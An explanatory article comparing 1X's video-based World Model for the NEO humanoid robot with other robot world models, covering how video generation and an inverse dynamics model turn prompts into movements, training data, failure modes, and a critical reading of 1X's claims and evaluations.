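# The 1X World Model compared with other video-based world models for robots

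## Robot policies, video models and the 1X announcement

The 1X World Model is a program that controls NEO, a humanoid robot that 1X sells for home use. Someone gives NEO an instruction in words. The program takes a picture from the robot's camera, generates a few seconds of video in which NEO carries out the instruction, infers which movements would produce what the video shows, and sends those movements to the motors. 1X, based in Palo Alto, California, announced the system on 12 January 2026.

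Many other robot policies turn an image and an instruction directly into movement, without generating video. Their developers train them on recordings of people steering robots remotely, which are slow and expensive to make. 1X bet that internet video could replace much of this data. Other groups made the same bet with different model designs. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*, a review of the field, lists systems from Ant Group, Mimic Robotics and NVIDIA itself. The video-generation company Runway has also released the weights of *Praxis-1*, a robot model that grew out of its video training.

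### What a policy does, and how developers train one

A policy is the program that chooses a robot's next movements from the camera images and the instruction. Take a task that 1X itself tried: NEO stands in front of a box of tissues and receives the prompt "pull tissue". The policy's input is those two words plus the observation, which means the camera images and the robot's readings of its own joint positions. Its output is a series of movements that bring the hand over the slot, close the fingers on the paper and lift. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, a survey, write this as a probability distribution:

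$$p(a_{t+1:t+k} \mid o_t, l)$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$, $l$ is the instruction, and $a_{t+1:t+k}$ is the next $k$ movements. Most current policies output this short sequence, called an action chunk, all at once. Chunks keep the motion coherent and slow the build-up of errors, which occurs because a small slip leaves the robot in a slightly unfamiliar position, where another slip is more likely. Predicting a distribution also matters because there are several good ways to pull a tissue. If one person reaches from the left and another from the right, a policy that averaged the two reaches could run the hand into the box.

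The most common general-purpose policy is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. Its developers start with a vision-language model, a network trained on a huge set of images and text that can answer questions about a photograph. They add an action head, which outputs movements instead of words, and train the combined model on recordings of robots at work. Some VLAs, such as Google's early RT-2, turn movements into tokens and predict them the way a language model predicts the next word. Others, such as π0 from the company Physical Intelligence, generate movements as continuous values.

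This pretraining mostly teaches the robot to recognize things. The network can find the tissue box and tell it from the book next to it. Captioned photographs teach it much less about how a sheet of paper behaves when two fingers pinch and lift it, so it has to learn that from robot recordings. NVIDIA calls this shortfall the grounding gap, and adds that several groups have seen a model lose some of its visual and language knowledge while learning to output movements. In the technical post that came with the January announcement, 1X (2026) said that tasks people find simple require tens of thousands of hours of robot data.

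Most such data comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through the task while a computer records the camera images and commands. Each recording requires a robot and an operator, and someone has to reset the scene after a failure. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PyRUA-DataFarm*, cite a price quote from China of 117 US dollars per hour of data, and a North American figure of 290 dollars per hour for labour alone. At those prices, ten thousand hours would cost roughly 1.2 to 2.9 million dollars, which a well-funded company can pay. The worse problem is that it must pay again for every new task, scene or camera position.

 

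Filming a person doing a task is much faster than teleoperating a robot. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) presents RoboTryOn, a method that turns films of people into robot data. In its comparison, teleoperation took two people and yielded about 14 minutes of demonstration per person-hour, while one person with a camera yielded about 45 minutes. People also finish each task sooner, so the gap in completed demonstrations was wider, with 38 from teleoperation and 214 from filming. *RoboPaint* (2026) reports a similar gap across six tasks: teleoperation took 2.57 times as long as human demonstration for picking and placing, and up to 5.33 times as long for chores such as folding clothes. All three papers promote a substitute for teleoperation, so their comparisons may be biased against it, but all three found it slower.

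The catch is that a film of a hand pulling a tissue contains no motor commands, and the hand is not NEO's.

### How a video model makes a clip

A text-conditioned video model takes a written description, often together with a first frame, and outputs a clip. Most current ones work by diffusion, which Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Video World Models*, describe as two processes that run in opposite directions. In the forward process, used only for training, the developers take a real clip and add random noise to it little by little until no picture remains:

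$$q(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) = \mathcal{N}\left(\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1},\ \beta_t I\right)$$

The clean clip is $x_0$, and $x_t$ is the same clip after $t$ steps of added noise, so $t$ does not refer to time in the video. The value $\beta_t$ sets how much noise is added at each step. The network receives the noisy clip and $t$, and predicts the added noise $\epsilon$. Training reduces the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$, where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction. Because the developers add the noise themselves, they always know the correct answer and can train on any video.

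To generate a clip, the program reverses this process. It starts from pure noise, has the network predict the noise, removes part of it, and repeats. The broad layout, such as where the box stands and where the arm comes in, tends to settle early, and fine texture late. Removing all the noise in one step would produce a blurry clip. Google DeepMind researcher Sander Dieleman explained why in a talk at AI Engineer (2026). Many clips are compatible with the same noise, and the best single prediction is something like their average. Flow matching, the other common method, trains the network to predict a velocity, which is the direction in which to push a noisy clip to make it clean. Mei and colleagues consider the two methods so similar that they explain only diffusion.

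Denoising raw pixels would take too much computation, so a separate network first compresses the video. Wan 2.1, an open video model that several robot systems build on, compresses video fourfold in time and eightfold in both height and width, according to NVIDIA. Each compressed cell covers 256 pixel positions. The model denoises in this smaller space, and a decoder turns the result back into frames.

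The words "pull tissue" enter the network through cross-attention, a mechanism that lets each part of the clip being generated draw on each part of the text. The first frame usually enters more directly, alongside the noisy input. Developers can also feed in a robot's joint positions, which turns the same kind of network into a simulator.

A standard diffusion model generates the whole clip at once, not frame by frame. According to MIT's *Hybrid AI model crafts smooth, high-quality videos in seconds*, this makes the process slow and rules out changes along the way. If someone nudges the tissue box after the first frame, the clip still shows the hand moving to where the box was.

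NVIDIA ran a quick test of how much a video model learns about robots from ordinary video, using Google's Veo 3.1 without any robot-specific tuning. The input was one frame of a robot arm beside a toaster, with a prompt to push the lever and then pick up an orange. In the single clip that Veo generated, the arm moved smoothly to both objects in the right order. But the lever never went fully down, and at moments the arm seemed to pull it up. The two-fingered gripper turned into a four-fingered hand, and the arm became a different robot with fewer joints. This is only one clip, and nobody outside Google can check what Veo trained on, but it suggests that a video model may plan a task sensibly while getting the robot's body wrong.

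### Three things called a world model

Broadly defined, a world model predicts how a scene will change, given an instruction or an action. Hou and colleagues use a version of this definition that counts both motor commands and sentences as "actions", but they add that the prediction must be useful to a robot. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* uses a stricter definition, which excludes ordinary video generators because they have no defined model of the world that they keep updating. In Live Science's *'World models' are the future of AI, but how do they work?*, the researcher Yunzhu Li says that video must be paired with action data, but Li's examples of action data include text labels, so captioned video would qualify.

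Within robotics the name covers three different programs, and 1X has used it for more than one of them.

A text-guided video model takes the photograph of the tissue box and the prompt, and outputs a clip of a tissue coming out. The clip contains no motor commands. Formally, the model is $p(o_{t+1:t+k} \mid o_t, l)$, a distribution over future images given the present image and the instruction. Hou and colleagues call this a passive world model.

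A simulator steered by robot actions instead models $p(o_{t+1:t+k} \mid o_t, a_{t+1:t+k})$, the probability of what the camera will show if the robot makes particular movements. If the planned reach ends three centimetres to the left of the slot, a good simulator shows the fingers closing on air, whereas a text-steered model would still show success. Developers use such simulators to test and train policies without a physical robot. 1X's 2024 and 2025 simulators, which had the same name as the January system, are of this type.

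A world action model is a policy that outputs movements, like a VLA, but its developers build it on a pretrained video model or other world model. According to *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026), a world action model couples the action to a prediction of what the camera will show, while a VLA produces only the action. The January system is a world action model that contains a text-steered video model.

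The probability notation shows why anyone would build a robot this way. Let $V$ stand for the future images and $A$ for the movements. By the chain rule,

$$p(V, A \mid o_t, l) = p(V \mid o_t, l)\; p(A \mid o_t, V, l)$$

The first factor on the right covers what should happen to the tissue, and the second which movements would make it happen. The first contains no motor commands, so developers can train it on video of anyone, and only the second needs recordings from a robot. 1X trains a separate network for each factor, while some other groups train one network for both.

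### What 1X announced

The central claim of 1X's press release of 12 January (1X, 2026) is that NEO can, in the words of chief executive Bernt Børnich, "transform any prompt into new actions—even without prior examples" of the task. Daniel Ho, a researcher at the company, extended the claim to objects that are new to NEO.

The accompanying video shows NEO packing a lunch box, working a toilet seat, opening a sliding door, ironing a shirt and brushing a person's hair. 1X presented all but the lunch box as tasks with no examples in NEO's dataset. The technical post adds two-handed tasks, which were also missing from the robot data. NEO was on sale at the time for $20,000 with early delivery, or $499 a month.

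Both claims need qualification. The system will generate a clip and a set of movements for any prompt, but the robot may still fail at the task, such as pulling a tissue from its box. In the post, 1X acknowledged that pouring and drawing remained difficult. "Without prior examples" means without examples of a robot doing the task. 1X did tune its video model on recordings of NEO, nearly all of which show it picking things up or putting them down, so the system had many examples of how NEO reaches and grasps. There are also many videos online of people ironing shirts. The wording in the post is narrower than Børnich's. 1X says there that it used neither large-scale pretraining on robot data nor "any related teleoperated demonstrations", and how much that excludes depends on what "related" means.

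The press release described NEO as collecting its own data and using it to master new abilities. The post reports no such experiment and presents self-improvement as the next step.

News coverage mostly repeated the claims and attributed them to 1X. Szkutak (2026), in *Neo humanoid maker 1X releases world model to help bots learn*, reported for TechCrunch that video lets NEO learn tasks outside its earlier training, "according to 1X". The headline of The Robot Report's *1X launches world model enabling NEO robot to learn tasks* (2026) describes the robot as learning "by watching videos", which could mislead readers. Developers trained the generator on video months earlier, and when NEO performs a task it gets a prompt and a camera image, not a video demonstration.

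1X credits the result to three kinds of training data and to NEO's body. The generator learns general regularities from internet video, such as how objects move and where people apply force. First-person video of people adds how handling objects looks to the person doing it, and the robot recordings add NEO's appearance and the way its joints move. The company also says that a movement copied from a person has a fair chance of working on NEO, because the robot has roughly human proportions and yields on contact somewhat as a human arm does.

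The tissue box example shows how hard it is to separate the contributions of internet video and robot recordings. Given the prompt "pull tissue", the system sometimes generated a clip of NEO picking up the whole box. The internet video may not have linked the word "pull" firmly enough to the right motion, or the robot recordings may have biased the generator towards picking things up, the action NEO performed most often in them. 1X doesn't explain the error, and it would be just as hard to tell how much each source contributed to a successful pull.

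It is unclear which part of such a skill comes from internet video and which part comes from robot data and the robot's body. There are two reasons to expect video to contribute a large share. It should be easier to infer a movement from a picture of the desired result than from an instruction alone, and a model that has already learned how words relate to visible changes may need fewer robot recordings to learn the rest. NVIDIA explicitly lists both ideas as hypotheses that have not yet been tested in clean, matched comparisons. Hou and colleagues likewise call it an open empirical question whether video models are better starting points for robot control than vision-language models of the same size.

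## How the 1X World Model turns a prompt into movement

When someone types or says "pull tissue" to NEO, a server receives the prompt and one frame from the robot's camera. There, a video model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) generates five seconds of video in which NEO's hand reaches for the slot and pulls out a tissue. An inverse dynamics model, which infers the movements that would turn one frame into a later one, converts the video into a sequence of movements that NEO then carries out.

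1X built its World Model on a pretrained video model that it doesn't name. The starting frame fixes the layout of the table and the position of NEO's arms, and the model predicts the rest of the clip. Generating the clip takes 11 seconds and extracting the movements takes one more, so NEO's hand starts moving after about 12 seconds. For now, NEO runs the whole sequence in open loop, meaning that it doesn't correct the plan once it starts moving. 1X describes replanning from new camera images as future work.

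### The inverse dynamics model

An inverse dynamics model works in the opposite direction to a simulator steered by robot actions: it goes from two pictures to the movement between them. 1X's version takes the frame at time $t$ and the frame $W$ steps later, with $W = 8$, and outputs the movements that lead from one to the other. In symbols, the description in 1X's post amounts to

$$\hat a_{t:t+W} = f_\theta\big(D(o_t),\, D(o_{t+W}),\, \epsilon\big), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

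where $o_t$ and $o_{t+W}$ are frames of the generated clip, $D$ is the Depth Anything backbone, $f_\theta$ is the flow-matching head, and $\epsilon$ is random noise.

Depth Anything is a network that other researchers trained to estimate how far each point in a single photograph is from the camera. 1X uses the network's internal features, lists of numbers that summarize each frame, as the input to the head. 1X doesn't explain this choice, but a likely reason is that an arm reaching away from the camera changes the picture much less than an arm moving sideways, so features built for estimating distance should help tell the two apart.

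The flow-matching head starts from random numbers and pushes them, step by step, towards a plausible sequence of movements, much as a video model turns noise into a clip. 1X hasn't published its training objective. The standard one, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVA*, write out for a video generator, looks like this with movements in place of video:

$$\big\| u_\theta(a_s, s, c) - (a - \epsilon) \big\|^2, \qquad a_s = (1-s)\,\epsilon + s\,a$$

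Here $a$ is a recorded sequence of movements, $s$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded movements), and $c$ is the features of the two frames. The difference $a - \epsilon$ points from the noise $\epsilon$ to the recorded movements, and the network $u_\theta$ learns to predict that direction from any point on the straight line between them.

1X adapted the two-frame design from DreamGen, an NVIDIA method for generating robot training data. *DreamGen* (Jang, Ye et al., 2025) used a single diffusion transformer with a general-purpose image encoder, where 1X has a depth backbone and a separate head. It also withheld the instruction and the robot's joint positions from the model so that the model would capture only how the robot moves. 1X's description likewise mentions only the two images. In the chain rule, the second factor also depends on the instruction, but omitting it should make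 little difference, because once the images are fixed, the words "pull tissue" add almost nothing about which movement connects them.

Other inverse dynamics models use different visual inputs. The one in *WoW* (Chi, Jia and colleagues, 2025) receives the current frame and the optical flow, a map of how far each point in the picture moves before the next frame. *WoW* uses consecutive frames, while 1X skips ahead by eight. At common video rates of 16 to 30 frames per second, eight frames last between a quarter and half a second. 1X says it chose this gap for efficiency, but the gap also gives the arm time to move far enough to measure. A much longer gap would leave the path uncertain, since a hand can get from one place to another by several routes.

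### Averaging the estimates

The windows overlap, so the model estimates each movement several times. It also starts from several different noise values for each window. 1X averages all the estimates that refer to the same moment $\tau$:

$$\bar a_\tau = \frac{1}{N\,|S_\tau|} \sum_{t \in S_\tau} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \hat a_\tau^{(t,n)}$$

$S_\tau$ is the set of windows that cover the moment $\tau$, and $N$ is the number of noise values. 1X doesn't state $N$ or how far the window moves each time. If it moves by one frame, as in DreamGen, eight windows cover each moment in the middle of the clip. The model's only inputs are the first and last frames of a window, so one garbled frame would spoil at most one of those eight estimates.

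Averaging the estimates is less risky here than in a policy that could reach from either the left or the right. The clip already shows which way the hand goes, so the remaining differences between estimates should mostly be noise. But if the other arm hides the hand in both frames, two very different movements may fit the pictures, and their average may fit neither.

Averaging also can't remove an error that all the estimates share. If the clip shows the hand in the wrong place, every window yields a movement towards that place. Wang and colleagues tested a related remedy in simulation, smoothing the extracted movements wherever they changed abruptly or broke the robot's motion limits. On three tasks, success was 53.0 percent without smoothing and 51.7 percent with it. They suggest that smoothing can't reliably repair a faulty clip and may distort movements that the task requires.

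### Why the training data includes random motion

1X trained the inverse dynamics model on 400 hours of unfiltered robot recordings, including random play and motions unrelated to any task. It wanted the model to track NEO's movements "anywhere". For the video model, 1X selected 70 hours of mostly successful-looking pick-and-place work.

The difference makes sense given what each model has to learn. The video model should generate sensible behaviour, so recordings of NEO moving aimlessly would teach it bad behaviour. The inverse dynamics model only has to recover whatever movement a clip contains. A fumbled grasp is as useful to it as a clean one, because the robot's log records the actual movement in both cases. Such data is also easier to collect, since nobody has to complete a task or discard the failures.

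Random motion also helps prevent the model from guessing the movement from the scene alone. In pick-and-place recordings, a hand above a cup nearly always goes down and closes. A model trained only on those could learn to output "go down and close" whenever a hand is above a cup, without measuring the movement. It would then fail on a clip of NEO ironing, where the hand above the shirt slides sideways. In random play, the scene doesn't predict the movement, so the model can reliably infer it only from the change between the two frames.

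1X hasn't reported how its model performs with less varied data, but *RoboWM-Bench* (2026) offers a comparison on another robot. It tests whether movements extracted from video work when a simulated robot carries them out. Its developers filmed successful trials with a real robot arm, extracted the movements from the films, and replayed them in simulation. With an inverse dynamics model trained on 50 real recordings per task, 71.4 percent of the replays succeeded. Training the model on a large set of simulated arm movements before the same real recordings raised the success rate to 95.7 percent. That supports training on plenty of movement data, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Chi and colleagues made a similar choice to 1X's, collecting 646,000 pairs of images and movements that densely cover the space their robot can reach.

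More data doesn't help with things the pictures leave out. When a hand is outside the frame, its movement is a guess. 1X tuned the video model on recordings with NEO's hands in view, which should make such clips less common. Force is harder to infer, because two frames may not show whether fingers resting on a sponge are pressing lightly or firmly. To handle this, 1X relies partly on NEO's body, which yields on contact.

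### Rejecting clips that NEO's body could not perform

Ordinary video training does not prevent a model from generating movements that NEO cannot make, such as bending its elbow beyond its range or moving its wrist faster than its top speed. 1X says it uses the inverse dynamics model's metrics and rejection sampling to keep movements within what NEO can do. Rejection sampling means generating several candidate clips (rollouts), scoring each one and discarding those that score badly. The company does not name the metrics it uses for this or give a threshold.

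It does describe one metric, which it uses during development to choose between saved versions of the video model. The developers take a recording of NEO, have the video model generate a clip of the same task, and run the inverse dynamics model on the clip. They then compare the extracted movements with the ones NEO really made, using a distance called dynamic time warping:

$$\mathrm{DTW}(A, \hat A) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j) \in \pi} \| a_i - \hat a_j \|$$

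Here $\pi$ pairs the steps of the two sequences while keeping both in order. Because one step may pair with several, a clip that shows the right reach at a slightly slower pace still scores well. But this metric can't filter clips for a new prompt, because it needs a recording of the correct movement.

A filter for new prompts has to work from the extracted movements alone. Wang and colleagues describe such a score in full, and 1X's may resemble it. From the joint positions $q_t$ and the time step $\Delta t$ they compute velocity, acceleration and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes:

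$$v_t = \frac{q_{t+1} - q_t}{\Delta t}, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{v_{t+1} - v_t}{\Delta t}, \qquad j_t = \frac{\alpha_{t+1} - \alpha_t}{\Delta t}$$

The score drops when acceleration or jerk is large, and drops further when velocity or acceleration exceeds what the robot can do. If the forearm jumps to a quite different place between one frame and the next, the implied velocity is very high and the clip scores badly. In the same three-task simulation, generating four clips per round of planning and picking the one with the best score raised success from 53.0 to 63.3 percent. Retraining the video model to produce higher-scoring clips worked about as well, at 65.0 percent, and needed only one clip per round.

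The score misses some failures. An arm that barely moves scores well, and so does one that moves smoothly towards the wrong object. The score can also miss clips in which the robot's body changes shape, because an inverse dynamics model outputs values for the robot's real joints whatever the clip shows. If the forearm grows by five centimetres on its way to the tissue, the model may still output a smooth, permissible reach that the real forearm is too short to complete. *RoboWM-Bench* reports failures of this kind, in which the gripper reaches its target in the video but the extracted joint positions put the real gripper somewhere else. Disagreement between the estimates that 1X averages might reveal such clips, but 1X doesn't mention checking for it.

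It is also unclear how much the filter affects results in practice. Apart from one study of the tissue task, all of 1X's reported trials generated only one clip per attempt, so there were no alternatives to choose from.

### Where the failures enter

A trial can fail because the clip is wrong or because the inverse dynamics model extracts the wrong movements from a good clip. The available evidence points mostly to the clip. Jang and colleagues replayed extracted movements in a simulated copy of their humanoid and concluded that the quality of the generated video was usually the bottleneck. The results in *RoboWM-Bench* support this. With real video as input, the better inverse dynamics model had a success rate of 95.7 percent across seven tasks. On the same tasks, the success rate averaged 47 percent with clips from the best video model, which the developers had tuned on 50 recordings per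 task. Part of that gap may still come from the inverse dynamics model, which was never trained on the artifacts of generated video. 1X has not published such a test for NEO.

When the prompt "pull tissue" produces a clip of NEO lifting the whole tissue box, the error occurs in the video model, as the prompt shapes the clip. The inverse dynamics model then correctly extracts a grasp of the box from the clip. Limits on speed and jerk don't prevent the mistake, because lifting a box is well within NEO's abilities.

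Comparing the clip with the prompt could catch this mistake before NEO moves. A person can do this at a glance, and 1X found that NEO almost never succeeded when it carried out visibly bad clips. In the tissue study, choosing the best of several clips improved the results. 1X suggests that a vision-language model could make the choice automatically, but leaves that to future work. Chi and colleagues built such a system. They tuned a vision-language model on questions about real and generated robot videos, such as whether the robot completed the task and whether the contact was plausible. When this model rejects a clip, another program rewrites the prompt to address the fault, and the video model generates a new clip.

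1X warns that objects may teleport in clips from video models not adapted to robots. It says its training greatly reduces these errors, but that clips can still violate object consistency and contact in subtle ways. For example, a sheet of tissue might jump the last two centimetres into NEO's fingers, or a cup might change shape as the hand closes around it.

These errors also start in the video model, and the inverse dynamics model is unlikely to expose them because its output describes the robot, not the cup. *RoboWM-Bench* includes a clip in which fingers touch an object without gripping it, and the object rises anyway. The hand's movement is feasible, but in simulation the object stays on the table. For the strongest video model's clips of human hands putting an object on a plate, every run made contact with the object, but the object left the table in only 75 percent of them. *Dream.exe*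 (2026), another test of generated manipulation videos, also found that spurious objects and inconsistent contacts led to clips that did not correspond to any valid robot movement.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that a movement-based score reveals little about objects. After they retrained their video model to improve that score, the share of clips in which human raters accepted the robot's own motion rose from 70.5 to 91.4 percent. The share in which they accepted the contact and object motion rose only from 83.3 to 86.2 percent. A critic that examines the whole picture is more likely to detect a cup that suddenly changes position, at least when the jump is visible, but it may well miss a grip that is slightly too shallow to hold.

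Sometimes the generated clip shows a successful grasp, but NEO's real hand closes in front of the object or moves past it. 1X attributes these misses to pretraining on single-camera video, which leaves the model poor at representing three-dimensional space.

Depth is hard to get right because moving an object away from the camera changes the image much less than moving it sideways. Suppose a hand 10 centimetres wide is 50 centimetres from the camera and appears 100 pixels wide. If it moves two centimetres sideways, it shifts by 20 pixels. If it moves two centimetres directly away from the camera, it shrinks by about four pixels. A video model can therefore draw the hand slightly too large or too small, and the clip will look fine even though the implied distance is centimetres off.

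According to 1X's explanation, the error starts in the video model. The inverse dynamics model could add to it because it also uses single-camera frames, although its depth backbone may reduce the added error. Further training on robot data reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In *RoboWM-Bench*, mistakes about where objects are in space remained common after the developers tuned a video model on data from their own robot.

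Of the failures 1X reports, this depth error is the hardest to catch in advance. The clip shows the right object and a successful grasp, so a human or automatic judge would probably approve it. The movements are smooth and within NEO's limits, so they also pass a check on speed and jerk. 1X proposes giving the model depth measurements or images from two cameras, which would address the cause of the error. Without either, the system would need a new camera image during the reach, when the gap between hand and tissue becomes visible and there is still time to close it.

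## What the video models are trained on

Since most failures seem to start with a faulty clip, the video model's training data matters a lot. 1X describes three stages of training, each using far less video than the one before, with footage closer to what NEO's own camera records.

### From web video to NEO

1X started from a 14-billion-parameter model already trained on web-scale video with captions. Because 1X doesn't name the model, nobody outside the company can say how many hours of video it was trained on or how much of that video showed robots. Many robot clips are online, including 1X's own promotional videos of NEO.

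Such a model can generate realistic clips, but 1X warns that they may show impossible movements, teleporting objects, or a viewpoint that doesn't match the robot's camera.

Next, 1X trained the model on 900 hours of egocentric video, which people film from their own point of view while they work. In this footage, hands reach into the picture from below, so it looks much more like NEO's view of a table than video shot from across the room does. 1X says that after this stage the model captured general manipulation but still struggled to generate videos of NEO doing anything.

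The last stage fixed that with the 70 hours of table-top recordings from NEO, which taught the model the robot's appearance and motion. 1X puts the share of picking and placing in them at 98.5 percent. Its chart, which counts segments and not hours, shows 69.4 percent picking, 29.3 percent placing and 1.3 percent other. (The first two add up to 98.7, so one of the figures is slightly off.)

1X argues from this narrowness that if NEO's recordings contain no two-handed work and the model still generates usable clips of it, the knowledge must come from video of people. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the knowledge comes from the web video or the 900 egocentric hours. I would also want to know what "other" contains, because even a small amount of relevant robot video might matter. If all segments were equally long, 1.3 percent of 70 hours would be about 55 minutes, and NVIDIA's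 DreamZero, a world action model, improved on unseen tasks after less than half an hour of extra video.

### Longer captions

Egocentric datasets often label a clip with only a few words. The label "wash dish" could describe someone rinsing a plate under a tap or scrubbing it with a sponge, so a model trained on both kinds of clip learns only a loose link between the words and the motion.

1X had a vision-language model write longer captions, a process it calls caption upsampling. 1X publishes no examples, but a longer caption for the second clip might say that the left hand holds the rim of a white plate while the right hand presses a sponge against it and moves in small circles. That caption would distinguish scrubbing from rinsing and include the contact that scrubbing requires.

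The idea comes from image generation, where OpenAI's DALL-E 3 followed prompts better after training on descriptive captions. 1X's second reason is that the original video model had trained on detailed text, so short labels would have been unfamiliar input.

A NEO user's prompt can be as short as any dataset label, such as "Pull tissue". 1X doesn't say whether the system also expands the prompt before generating a clip. If it doesn't, a model trained on long descriptions gets only two words, which might contribute to mistakes like picking up the whole tissue box.

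### Choosing a checkpoint

During training, developers periodically save copies of the network, called checkpoints, and the last one isn't always the best for the robot. 1X chooses among them by dynamic time warping distance, which it uses to compare extracted movements with recorded ones.

An example shows why 1X might prefer this to a step-by-step comparison. Suppose NEO's hand moved 10 centimetres towards a cup and stopped. In one checkpoint's generated clip, the hand makes the same reach but starts one step late. In another checkpoint's clip, the hand starts on time but stops two centimetres short.

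| Movement | Hand position at each step (cm) | Sum of step-by-step differences | Dynamic time warping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded on NEO | 0, 5, 10, 10 | – | – |
| Starts late | 0, 0, 5, 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Stops short | 0, 5, 8, 8 | 4 | 4 |

The step-by-step sum is lower for the clip that stops short, even though its hand never reaches the cup. Dynamic time warping matches the late clip's two zeros with the recording's single zero, and the late clip's single ten with the recording's two tens, which reduces the late clip's distance to zero. No pairing reduces the other clip's distance, because the closest it gets to 10 is 8.

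The measure doesn't penalize bad timing, even in tasks where timing matters, such as pouring. It also penalizes a clip in which NEO takes a good route that differs from the recorded one. 1X doesn't say whether it drew the recordings for comparison from the same pool as its 70 hours. If it did, the measure would favour the checkpoint that is best at picking things up, which may not be the best one for ironing.

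### Removing the human video and the captions

To test the effects of the egocentric stage and the captions, 1X compared the full model with a version that skipped the egocentric stage and another that both skipped it and used the original short captions.

In the first test, people rated generated videos. 1X assembled three sets, each with 500 pairs of a starting image and a prompt:

- The familiar set resembled the robot training data. It was mostly picking and placing, made harder by clutter and awkward object positions.
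- The new-task set included whisking in a bowl, pulling a tissue, picking the bigger of two objects and using both hands, all filmed against simple backgrounds.
- The synthetic set contained only picking, but an image generator had made the starting frames, with household objects and rooms unlike those in the robot data.

Annotators accepted a video if it was physically plausible, completed the task and fitted NEO's body and abilities. Longer captions raised the acceptance rate on all three sets. Egocentric video raised it on the new tasks and the synthetic scenes, so it seems to help with unfamiliar motions and surroundings. Its effect on the familiar set was neutral or negative.

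1X plots these rates but doesn't print the values. The chart's axis ends at 80 percent, so annotators apparently rejected at least 20 percent of each version's videos on every set. With 500 videos per set, a gap of more than about six percentage points between two versions is unlikely to be due to chance.

1X explains the result on the familiar set by suggesting that egocentric data may "dilute the post-training mix" where NEO's own recordings already cover the task well. The wording is a little odd because 1X describes the human video and the robot recordings as separate stages, though perhaps some human video stays in the mix during the last stage. In either case, human video helps where robot data is missing and may slightly reduce performance where robot data already covers the task well.

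In the second test, the NEO robot attempted each of six tasks 30 times with each of the three versions, for a total of 540 trials. The tasks were steaming a shirt, grabbing a bag of chips, opening a sliding door, ironing a shirt, using a watering can and scrubbing a dish. 1X kept the setting and the robot the same and didn't filter the clips.

Grabbing chips was the only task within the distribution of the robot data, and all three versions did about equally well on it. Scrubbing a dish was the hardest task. Only the full model ever succeeded at it, because the two reduced versions misinterpreted the instruction.

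This is the most striking result in the post, because it involves a new task on a physical robot and better captions and more human video ought to fix the failure. But with only 30 trials, the reduced versions may still be able to occasionally succeed at scrubbing. A version that succeeds once in ten attempts has about a 4 percent chance of failing 30 times in a row. On the other tasks, two versions would have to differ by roughly 25 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

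1X also says it didn't blind the evaluation or control for the choice of checkpoint. The people running the trials may have known which version they were testing, and one version might have done better because 1X happened to save a good copy of it.

The comparison includes no version trained on egocentric video with short captions, so the effect of longer captions was measured only in models that skipped the egocentric stage. 1X introduced longer captions because egocentric datasets are poorly labelled, but the comparison doesn't measure how much they help with that data. More importantly, every version started from the same web-trained model, so the experiments don't measure how much web video contributes, though 1X credits it with much of NEO's ability to generalize.

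Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) compares pretraining on web video with pretraining on video of teleoperated robots, both from scratch. After fine-tuning, the robot placed objects with an average final error of 16.1 centimetres for web video and 16.0 for robot video, a difference well within the uncertainty over 93 evaluation pairs. According to *Runway Praxis-1* (2026), a post on a Korean PyTorch forum, the error had fallen from about 18 centimetres as pretraining video increased from 10 hours to 1,000.

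So web video substituted well for robot video in this experiment, but the gain from either was modest. A hundred times more video reduced the error by about two centimetres, to 16 centimetres, which is still wider than most cups. Runway gives no success rates for this comparison.

### How much data other systems use

Other groups have trained their models on very different amounts of robot data. DreamZero, at the low end, used about 500 real-world hours and was built on a 14-billion-parameter version of the Wan video model. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which introduced DreamZero, found that varied recordings worked better than repetitive ones for the same number of hours. 1X's 70 hours of robot data are extremely repetitive, so its video model has to get most of its variety from video of people.

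Robbyant, Ant Group's robotics company, trained LingBot-VA on about 16,000 hours of data. *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (Li, Zhang et al.) describes all of it as robot manipulation data, but it includes simulated robots and recordings that people made with handheld grippers. The full release of InternData-A1, one of the simulated sources, contains 7,434 hours, according to *Zeva-Ego* (2026). If Robbyant used all of it, nearly half of the training data came from that simulated source.

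*Being-H0.7* (2026) describes a model that the BeingBeyond team trained on human and robot recordings, including what the team calls large-scale egocentric video. The model starts from a vision-language model and generates no video when it controls a robot, so it is less comparable to the 1X World Model.

| System | Starting model | Human video | Robot data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1X World Model | Unnamed video model, 14 billion parameters | 900 hours, egocentric | 70 hours for the video model, 400 for the inverse dynamics model |
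| DreamZero | Wan, 14 billion parameters | 12 minutes, in a separate experiment | About 500 hours |
| LingBot-VA | Wan 2.2, 5 billion parameters | No separate total | About 16,000 hours, including simulation and handheld grippers |
| Being-H0.7 | Vision-language model | Egocentric, described as large-scale | Robot recordings mixed with the human video |
| Praxis-1 | Runway's own video model | No total in the announcements | No total in the announcements |

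Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) says that Praxis-1 has 27 billion parameters and adapts to new robots with light fine-tuning. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics* that for one partner's humanoid, this meant 30 minutes of examples of handling planks, after which the robot cleared a pile in six out of ten attempts. Those 30 minutes aren't directly comparable to 1X's 470 hours, because they came on top of whatever robot data Runway had already used.

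Several other projects used far more human video than 1X, which used 900 hours of egocentric footage. *UniWAM* (2026) lists about 5,000 hours each of robot and human data. *DreamDojo* trained its simulator on 44,000 hours of egocentric video and then on a small amount of data from the target robot. According to the website gmagazine, Dyna Robotics pretrained its Dyna-2 model on more than a million hours of egocentric video, after testing smaller amounts starting at 1,000 hours, slightly more than 1X used.

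### Does 1X avoid large-scale robot data?

1X says that its model generalizes "without pre-training on large-scale robot data". Whether this is true depends on which data one counts and how much one considers large-scale.

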